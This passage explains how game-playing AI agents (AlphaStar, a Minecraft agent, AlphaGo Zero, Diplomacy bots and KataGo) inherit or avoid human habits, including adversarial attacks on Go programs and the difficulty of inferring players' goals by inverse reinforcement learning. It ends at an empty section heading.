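Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the replays. In the second game against the human player MaNa, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached a rate of 615 actions a minute, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa reached that speed early in the game by switching between the workers and the main building without giving any new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, moving units, choosing targets and using special abilities.

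Korzekwa found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute for five seconds of combat, with perfect accuracy and no spam clicking. In 15 games between professionals, no player clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat after Korzekwa excluded useless clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. This is good evidence that AlphaStar was superhumanly fast in battle. We can't infer from it why DeepMind set the limits where it did, because an agent could still have spam clicked between battles or earlier in its training.

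The version of AlphaStar that reached the top league later in 2019 had a stricter limit of 22 actions every five seconds. DeepMind explains that the game could count each of these as up to three actions, so the limit allowed up to 792 actions a minute on the game's own counter. Vinyals and colleagues also published the average number of actions per minute for the agents and human players, and how many of those the game counted as effective.

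| Race | AlphaStar, all actions | AlphaStar, effective | People, all actions | People, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 260 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 234 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 317 | 205 |

About 30% to 35% of the human players' actions had no effect, compared with about 9% to 19% of AlphaStar's. So the final agent still spam clicked, but much less than people did. Its fastest bursts of effective actions were also slower than the fastest human bursts.

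Another test gives some reason to doubt the claim that a strict limit would have crippled the agent. In the simplified setting, halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. If useless clicks had been using up much of the agent's allowance, halving the limit should have lowered the rating more. However, the limit applied only to non-duplicate actions, so clicks that exactly repeated an earlier command may not have counted towards it.

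These results make it unlikely that spam clicking forced DeepMind to give the final agent a generous limit. They don't settle what happened in 2018, when the agent had a different interface and limits, or show how the habit declined. Vinyals and colleagues published no comparable rates for the human copies, so the copies may have clicked less than people from the start. To find out whether reward training removed the habit, researchers would need to count useless clicks before and after that training, with the same limit and interface.

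### From Minecraft videos to a diamond pickaxe

The Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues (2022) was trained in a similar way, but on ordinary internet videos instead of replay files. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of video. They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "timelapse", "multiplayer" or "playstation". Paid workers then sorted 8,800 images into clean footage of the game's survival mode, survival footage with logos or other overlays, and everything else. A classifier trained on these labels checked three frames a second, and the team kept only clean stretches at least five seconds long.

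The cleaning left about 70,000 hours of video. It improved the pictures but didn't select for good play, so it kept clean videos of players wandering aimlessly and removed videos of experts that had a webcam picture in the corner.

The team did filter out one kind of behaviour, doing nothing. People press no key and leave the mouse still in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something or taking a break. Early clones often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, so most of their idling was a copying error. After the researchers removed the idle frames from the training data, the clones crafted more. Later tests suggested that removing only pauses of three frames or longer worked slightly better.

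One version still idled often even though its training data contained no idle frames. It chose each key independently, so it sometimes happened to choose none. The team fixed this by making the network choose combinations of keys.

The main clone had 500 million parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 graphics processors. It chopped down trees, hunted animals, swam and took items from chests in villages. It also climbed by "pillar jumping", which means repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. It couldn't make wooden tools without further training.

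For the reward stage, the team used a smaller clone with about 248 million parameters and gave it ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. This requires a long chain of items, including wooden and stone tools, a furnace, iron and three diamonds. The agent earned a total of 1 point for its first eight logs, 4 points for an iron pickaxe, 8/3 points for each diamond and 8 points for each diamond pickaxe. Training took about 1.4 million games.

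Baker and colleagues had trouble choosing the weight of the KL penalty because a high weight stopped the agent from pursuing the reward properly and a low one let it forget what it had learned from people. They started with a weight of 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which would have brought it down to about 0.03. This protected human skills at first but let the agent abandon them later if they didn't increase its reward.

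| Starting point | KL penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Clone of general Minecraft videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Clone given extra training on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Clone given extra training on early-game videos | Yes | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The agent that didn't start from a copy of human play never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first thing a player does. The clone of general videos got through most of the chain but never learned to smelt iron. Its training videos included people using furnaces, but Baker and colleagues think the clone was too unlikely to smelt iron on its own, even with the right materials. An agent gets no reward for an action it never performs, so it may never learn one that the human copy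 almost never performs.

The agent trained without a KL penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 games. It could still make the four items that the clone could make, but it learned to make no others. While earning its first rewards for logs and planks, it probably lost skills that hadn't yet earned rewards, such as making a wooden pickaxe. The comparison is imperfect because this agent also trained with a lower learning rate, the best of five that the team tried, and because each result comes from a single training run.

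The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of ten-minute games and found diamonds in 15%. People were better at the final step, making a diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of games.

The final agent showed several human routines. It dug in efficient patterns, explored caves, returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burned its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron tools. These routines probably came from the videos, since the agent that started from a random network never got far enough to need them, but reward training may have refined or rediscovered some of them. Baker and colleagues didn't count how often the players in the videos, the clone, and the final agent did each one.

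The agent didn't often do other things that the designers expected from a sensible player. Torches light up a mine and keep enemies from appearing, but the agent rarely put them down. It also collected coal but rarely used it as fuel. The team rewarded it for having these items, not for using them as a person would. The results also don't show whether training removed any of the players' bad habits. The team measured which items the agent obtained, so a useless habit that didn't slow it down much would not have affected the results.

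### Which habits does a reward remove?

Training for reward removes habits that lower the reward by a large enough amount, and often enough, to affect what the AI learns. The formula for the KL penalty gives a rough idea of how much the size of the loss matters. The table applies it to some of the earlier examples, treating each habit as a single decision and the chance of winning as the value of that decision.

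| Habit | How often people do it | Chance of winning with the habit, and without it | Agent's rate at a weight of 0.1 | Agent's rate at a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the pawn and losing the queen | 70% | 10%, 50% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Attacking too early | 60% | 48%, 53% | 48% | 36% |
| Insults that don't affect the result | 10% | 50%, 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Stalling until the opponent quits | 20% | 60%, 47.5% | 47% | 75% |

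The blunder almost disappears, while the early attack remains common. The insults stay at exactly the human rate because dropping them would gain the agent nothing and incur a penalty. Stalling becomes more common because it helps the agent win. Removing the penalty would let the agent abandon the early attack completely, but it would also make stalling universal. The insults might then become rarer or more frequent by chance, since they would not affect the reward.

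The harm from a habit can also be spread over so many actions that each one barely matters. Suppose 1,000 useless clicks together lower a player's chance of winning by one percentage point. Each click then lowers the probability of winning by only 0.00001. If people make such a click at 90% of opportunities, an agent with a penalty weight of 0.05 will make it at 89.998% of them. Even without the penalty, the agent would have to distinguish a one-point change in win rate from luck, which takes tens of thousands of games. A limit on actions can make the habit easier to remove, because a useless click then uses up an action that the agent could have taken in battle.

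Serious mistakes can also survive if the agent rarely gets a chance to make them. Suppose the position with the tempting pawn comes up once in 100,000 games. In a million training games, the agent will face it about ten times, and if it chooses the safe move as often as humans do, it will try that move about three times. That is too few to show that the move is better, unless the agent can apply what it has learned from similar positions. An opponent who knows about the mistake could steer every game towards that position. AlphaStar's exploiters partly address this by seeking out the main agents' weaknesses, so that mistakes that would seldom matter in ordinary games lead to losses.

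## What is lost when human play is left out?

An agent can't inherit players' habits if its designers leave human games out of its training. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Starting from human play didn't confine AlphaGo to human habits. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators. The engineers put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000.

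In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from a random network and learned entirely from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". For each position, the network gives every move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the final result, $v$. Training repeats three steps:

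1. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The search produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$.
2. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result, $z$, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters. The second term is essentially the behaviour cloning loss, except that the demonstrations come from the program's own search instead of a person.

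For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. They then tested the networks on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-play program was beating it within a day of training. The self-play networks were also better at predicting which professional would win. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the published errors are lower for self-play.)

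After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human data. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same learning method but began by imitating people. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11. However, unlike AlphaGo Zero, Master also used features of the board that its designers had chosen by hand.

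Human games gave AlphaGo a useful starting point, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them, through self-play. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use before it began playing its own variations more often. A program that plays like people therefore hasn't necessarily copied them.

### Why Go didn't need human partners

Go has two players, fixed rules and a single reward at the end, as Dean points out. A program can therefore play and score as many games as it needs without people. One player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's mistake can only help. In such games, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, humanlike or not, as long as the game favors neither side.

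*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how cooperation differs from competition. In the competitive game, the agent picks the option that guarantees it 3 points even against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent starts a plan worth 8 points, but the person makes the wrong move and they both get 1.

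A self-play agent can also have trouble with people who make no mistakes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. This works perfectly between those agents, but a person would have no reason to interpret the hint that way.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The team built five kitchens, some cramped and some requiring the cooks to pass ingredients to each other.

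The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen. They trained one clone on half of the recordings to serve as a practice partner, and a second clone on the other half to stand in for people during tests. They then compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained by reinforcement learning alongside the first clone.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human stand-in, and they struggled even to match a plain clone. The agents trained with a clone did much better. Population-based training, in which an agent learns with a group of other agents, had much the same problem as self-play.

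The team then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent that practised with a clone scored higher than both kinds of agent trained without human data. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. In some cases, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together. Its advantage over the other agents was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

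Some of those habits were easy to see. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. Using one pot is reasonable if the other cook does the same. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually moved as if everyone would travel in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The agents had nobody to copy, so these habits were neither inherited flaws nor copying errors.

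The practice partner was a poor copy of people. It sometimes got stuck, so Carroll and colleagues made it take a random action whenever it stayed in one place for three steps. The agent might have benefited because its partner was unpredictable, which forced it to cope with more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Later work suggests that training with varied partners can replace some of the human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six such methods in a study with 73 participants and reports that its own method,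 which uses a population of self-play partners, coordinated best.

Varied training partners help only if some of them act as people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup scores quickest and tomato soup takes many extra moves. Someone who dislikes onions may still choose tomatoes. Agents trained only to score will all make onion soup, however much their methods vary. An agent that had practised with such a group spoiled a person's tomato soup.

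### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy without messages is a harder test because seven players have to form alliances using only their moves. DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), learned this game entirely through self-play. Another version, trained for a two-player variant that pits France against Austria, beat top human players with an average score of 78% after an adjustment for luck.

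The seven-player version did worse against agents that used human data. One of these was SearchBot, which searches among moves suggested by a model that imitates human play. In the table, one agent of the first type plays six copies of the second, so an equal share would be 14.3%.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
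| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The results between DORA and SearchBot are better explained by different conventions than by a simple difference in strength. One DORA playing six SearchBots did not score above 14.3%, an even share among seven players, yet one SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Suppose two allies can capture a territory if one attacks and the other supports that attack. Either may be the attacker, but they fail if both attack or both support. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, and the reward does not favor the one people use. Even two runs of the same training method settled on incompatible conventions.

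### Searching close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced a way to plan without abandoning human conventions. Its method for Diplomacy, piKL, works as follows:

1. A copy of human play suggests up to 30 likely moves for each player.
2. The program simulates the turn many times. Each time, it samples a move for every player and uses a value network to estimate how well each alternative would have done.
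3. After each simulation, it updates every player's move probabilities according to

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

Here $Q_{t-1}(a)$ is the average value of move $a$ so far, $\tau(a)$ is its probability under the human copy, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the players stick to human play. The number $\kappa$ shrinks as the simulations continue, which brings the result closer to the KL-penalty formula in the previous section. Because the rule applies to every player, the agent also plans for opponents who behave somewhat like people.

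With $\lambda$ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, but scored 1.4 times as high against six imitation agents. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher and predicted human orders about 6% better than the same kind of search without the penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* also covered another search with a similar effect. This search made Maia both stronger at chess and better at predicting human moves. It worked in Go too, where it raised the accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the plain copy while still predicting people better. On balance, the search must have replaced moves that people wouldn't have made, which is good evidence that many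 of the plain copy's mistakes were copying errors.

### A tournament against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended piKL from planning to training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play in which $\lambda$ varied, as if some players stuck closely to human habits and others mostly tried to score. Diplodocus itself then played with a low $\lambda$, so it expected human conventions from the others but was freer to depart from them. (CICERO's planning program strikes a similar balance.)

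The team tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The table also includes scores from separate games among AI agents. The ranks cover the 43 people and agents that played at least five tournament games.

| Agent | How its training used human play | Score among agents | Score against people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
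| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% | 32 |
| DNVI | As a starting point | 15% | – | – |
| DNVI-NPU | As a starting point and a source of possible moves | 20% | – | – |
| BRBot | As a model of its opponents | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Through a penalty that could be very weak | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Through a penalty that was always fairly strong | 28% | 27% | 1 |

The scores against people have margins of error of 3 or 4 points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best players, or even BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early. But three human experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

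DORA scored only slightly less than an equal share against people, so its strange conventions weren't disastrous, but they seem to have kept it from turning its skill into wins. The scores among agents also suggest that starting from human play isn't enough to preserve human conventions. It added only 2 points to DORA's score, while both versions of Diplodocus, which kept a penalty throughout training, scored at least 15 points more than DORA. The agents planned their moves differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole gain. However, DNVI moved away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting people well as its score rose.

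### A blind spot that amateurs don't share

Even in Go, where conventions don't matter, self-play can leave a program with serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learned through self-play. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to its parameters.

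Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. The team then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
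2. It then surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but ignores the danger, often remaining more than 99% confident of winning until just before it loses the stones.

| KataGo's search for each move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulated continuations | 97.3% |
| 10 million simulated continuations | 72% |

KataGo plays far better than any person at the second setting, and at the third it can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot the huge advantage of nine extra stones at the start. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies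 in Go*, the attack also works on several other superhuman programs.

KataGo can't have inherited this blind spot from human games, because it didn't learn from them. In self-play, the same program played both sides, so if neither side tried to surround a ring of stones, the mistake never led to a loss. Training without human games keeps a program from copying people's mistakes, but it doesn't provide an opponent who can spot the mistakes the program makes on its own.

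DORA was vulnerable too. An opponent trained to exploit its two-player version won 90.5% of their games. That is less surprising, because players in Diplomacy move at the same time and a fixed opponent's habits are easier to exploit.

The experiments don't show that training on human games would have protected KataGo. Such large rings may be rare in human games too. Amateurs can see the danger because they know to check whether a group is running out of empty points, but a network might not learn to do this from a record of moves. A good test would be to train the same network on human games and see whether the attack still works.

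### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-written positions, with the attack already under way, to start 0.08% of the program's self-play games. People thus supplied situations that self-play rarely reached. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended version, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring of stones.

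In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, to which the developer had added new positions as online players found them. They also tried nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo learned to defend. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | KataGo's search for each move | New adversary's win rate |
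|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 continuations | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 continuations | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 continuations | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 continuations | 42% |

The adversary in the first row found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other adversaries still used rings. A person could defend against the new rings about as easily as the old ones, but KataGo didn't apply what it had learned from one shape to the next.

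The team also replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design used in most language models. The resulting program played at professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may lead a program to explore less. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. No defence published since appears to have solved the problem.

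In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to the Korean news report *Ten Years of AlphaGo Shock* (Kang, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026) describes Shin shrinking the contested area early in the second game and protecting his lead, which is ordinary good play.

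The following month, former world number one Ke Jie said on a livestream that a person could beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be clueless. According to iFeng's *Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026), he said this could work even if the person gave the program a nine-stone handicap. Ke offered no measured results, but the Go expert on Wang's team had already won with the same handicap.

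## Can players' values be read from their play?

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, uses people's actions to estimate what they want, so nobody has to define good play in advance. If this works, a program could learn what a player was trying to do and then do it better, without copying the player's mistakes.

Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped that inferred rewards would help to model human and animal learning and give artificial agents goals. They also noted that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. For example, a chess player's goal can be written as "win the game", but a list of the player's moves in every possible position would be too long to write down.

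### How choices reveal a reward

A program can't infer anything from a choice without an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they take better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the choices approach perfection. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes this model as the most popular one for imperfect choice in reward inference. A program using the model compares candidate rewards and favours those that make the recorded actions most probable.

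The model allows for occasional blunders. Suppose a safe chess move gives a 50% chance of winning and a blunder gives 10%. With $\beta$ at 5, the model predicts that a player who wants to win will choose the safe move about 88% of the time, so a few blunders won't lead the program to infer the wrong goal.

The exponential model works badly when most players make the same mistake. Of the 100 chess players in the example, 70 capture a pawn and lose their queen. The model implies that players value the more common action more. With $\beta$ at 5, they must value the capture 0.17 more than the safe move, although it lowers their chance of winning by 40 percentage points. From this position alone, the program would infer that the players prefer to lose. Evidence from other positions could outweigh this, but the program would then have to treat the 70 captures as an extremely unlikely set of random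 errors.

Even perfect play leaves some doubt about what the player wants. A driver who always takes the tunnel in a racing game may want to finish quickly or may like the tunnel. Both aims fit the recordings equally well, but they predict different choices on a new track where the tunnel is slow. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats this ambiguity as the central difficulty in using an inferred reward in a new environment. Games between several players add to the problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible, and proposes instead finding a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

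Extra assumptions can remove this kind of doubt. The survey mentions a 2026 result showing that researchers can identify the reward exactly if they know a policy that would earn the person zero on average in every situation. Watching perfect players in enough different environments also helps, but human players make mistakes.

### Two explanations for a lost queen

Suppose a player leaves a queen where the opponent can take it. The player may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or may have wanted to lose and chosen a good way to do it.

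Even with the player's other games as evidence, the moves alone don't prove that the player wants to win. A player who usually finds strong moves could want to lose and be remarkably bad at it, though most of us would reject that explanation at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any planner $p$, there is an opposite planner $-p$, which responds to each reward as $p$ would respond to its negative. Therefore

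$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Reversing both the aim and the way of pursuing it leaves every move unchanged. The same chess player also fits several stranger descriptions:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| To lose | Badly, making the moves that the player above would make in order to win |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule that happens to give these moves |
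| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | As badly as possible |

All five descriptions predict the same move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so recording more games can't show which description is right.

A natural reply is to choose the simplest description that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. Their case has three parts:

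1. Any aim fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
2. Useless descriptions, such as the last three in the table, are among the simplest.
3. The description that people would find reasonable is more complex.

### Does the argument hold?

Any aim fits any behaviour, because for any reward and any policy, one can define a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. An agent that knew nothing about the person's aim also couldn't limit its risk by acting cautiously. Whatever it did, it would fall short under some possible aim by at least half of the greatest shortfall possible. These results alone aren't very worrying, because they allow absurd planners.

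More surprisingly, a preference for simplicity gives little reason to reject the three useless descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting planner and reward can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines can then turn the policy into any of the three useless descriptions. For example, the program can give a reward of 1 for each move the policy makes and 0 for every other move, and add a planner that always takes the highest reward. The useless descriptions are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits.

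This reasoning is sound for ordinary programming languages, though someone could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't fix the simplicity rule. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help either, because the simplest reward is one under which the player wants nothing. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails in a similar way.

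The claim that the reasonable description is more complex is much less clear, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. They point out that this description would have to specify every human bias exactly. In one experiment they cite, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program that reproduces human behaviour has to include such details, whether or not it separates aims from errors. If people do act by pursuing aims with a flawed planner, describing the aims and the planner might be the shortest way to describe what they do.

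Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable description contains information that behaviour doesn't, because people disagree about what is rational. That is true, but extra information doesn't always make a description longer. The laws of physics can be used to work out what would have happened if events had started differently, and a full list of events can't. Yet the laws and a starting point may be shorter than the list. Their last argument is that thinkers have searched for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one. This is weak evidence, since short answers can be hard to find.

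The conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the same play can still be described as that of a player who wants to lose. That description differs from the reasonable one by little more than two minus signs. We could still strictly choose the shorter description, but which one is shorter could depend on the programming language used, and that is a poor basis for inferring that a player wants to win.

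### Adding assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Somebody has to supply such an assumption to read chess players' values from their play. It might be enough to make the sensible assumption that people who enter rated games usually want to win.

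Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has very strong cards and stays in, although Bob is betting as if his are even better. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stays in when that chance is high or low.

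This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and human brains don't have named variables. We could ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. To rely on it, we would have to assume that she is honest and understands her own motives.

Direct questions can still be useful when people are willing to help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who demonstrate a task while attending to only some of its features. The robot points them to the features they neglected and collects further demonstrations. It doesn't treat the old and new demonstrations as equally informative about every feature, because people were attending to different things in each.

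### Christiano's argument about mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a practical direction. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety site, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, then asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and argues that it remains wide open.

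Researchers usually improve a model of human behaviour by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model would also reproduce the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a program needs a way to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. More accurate predictions don't provide one, because the mistakes are part of the behaviour being predicted. Christiano therefore writes that the model of errors "isn't an afterthought".

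The chess models that outplayed their demonstrators at a low sampling temperature relied on a simple model of human mistakes, even though nobody gave them a list of those mistakes. Choosing the most common move treats every rarer move as an error. AlphaGo Zero didn't need a model of human mistakes, but its designers specified what counted as a win.

Christiano accepts that simple error models can work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is far harder to say what a person without flaws would do. He also doubts that people are rational agents with some noise added. He suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to know.

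### Modelling particular errors

Some researchers have tried to build more realistic errors into reward inference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) considered people who have false beliefs or whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer, such as someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

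To represent temptation, their model divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels worth only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to taking the $100 on the thirtieth day.

Evans and colleagues applied this to simulated people choosing where to eat. One sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience explains the route. If somebody walks towards a closed noodle shop and then eats elsewhere, the program can test the explanation that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

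In one test, a person bought doughnuts on two of three trips and took the longer route to the café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The test shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it can't show that either are right, because the person in the example was invented. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

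Players also often err by not planning far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act and then plan again, which makes it possible to infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. In the pawn capture, a player who looks only one move ahead sees a free pawn but not the loss of the queen. A program that allowed for short planning could conclude that the 70 players wanted to win and hadn't looked far enough ahead.

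### When mistakes reveal more than good play

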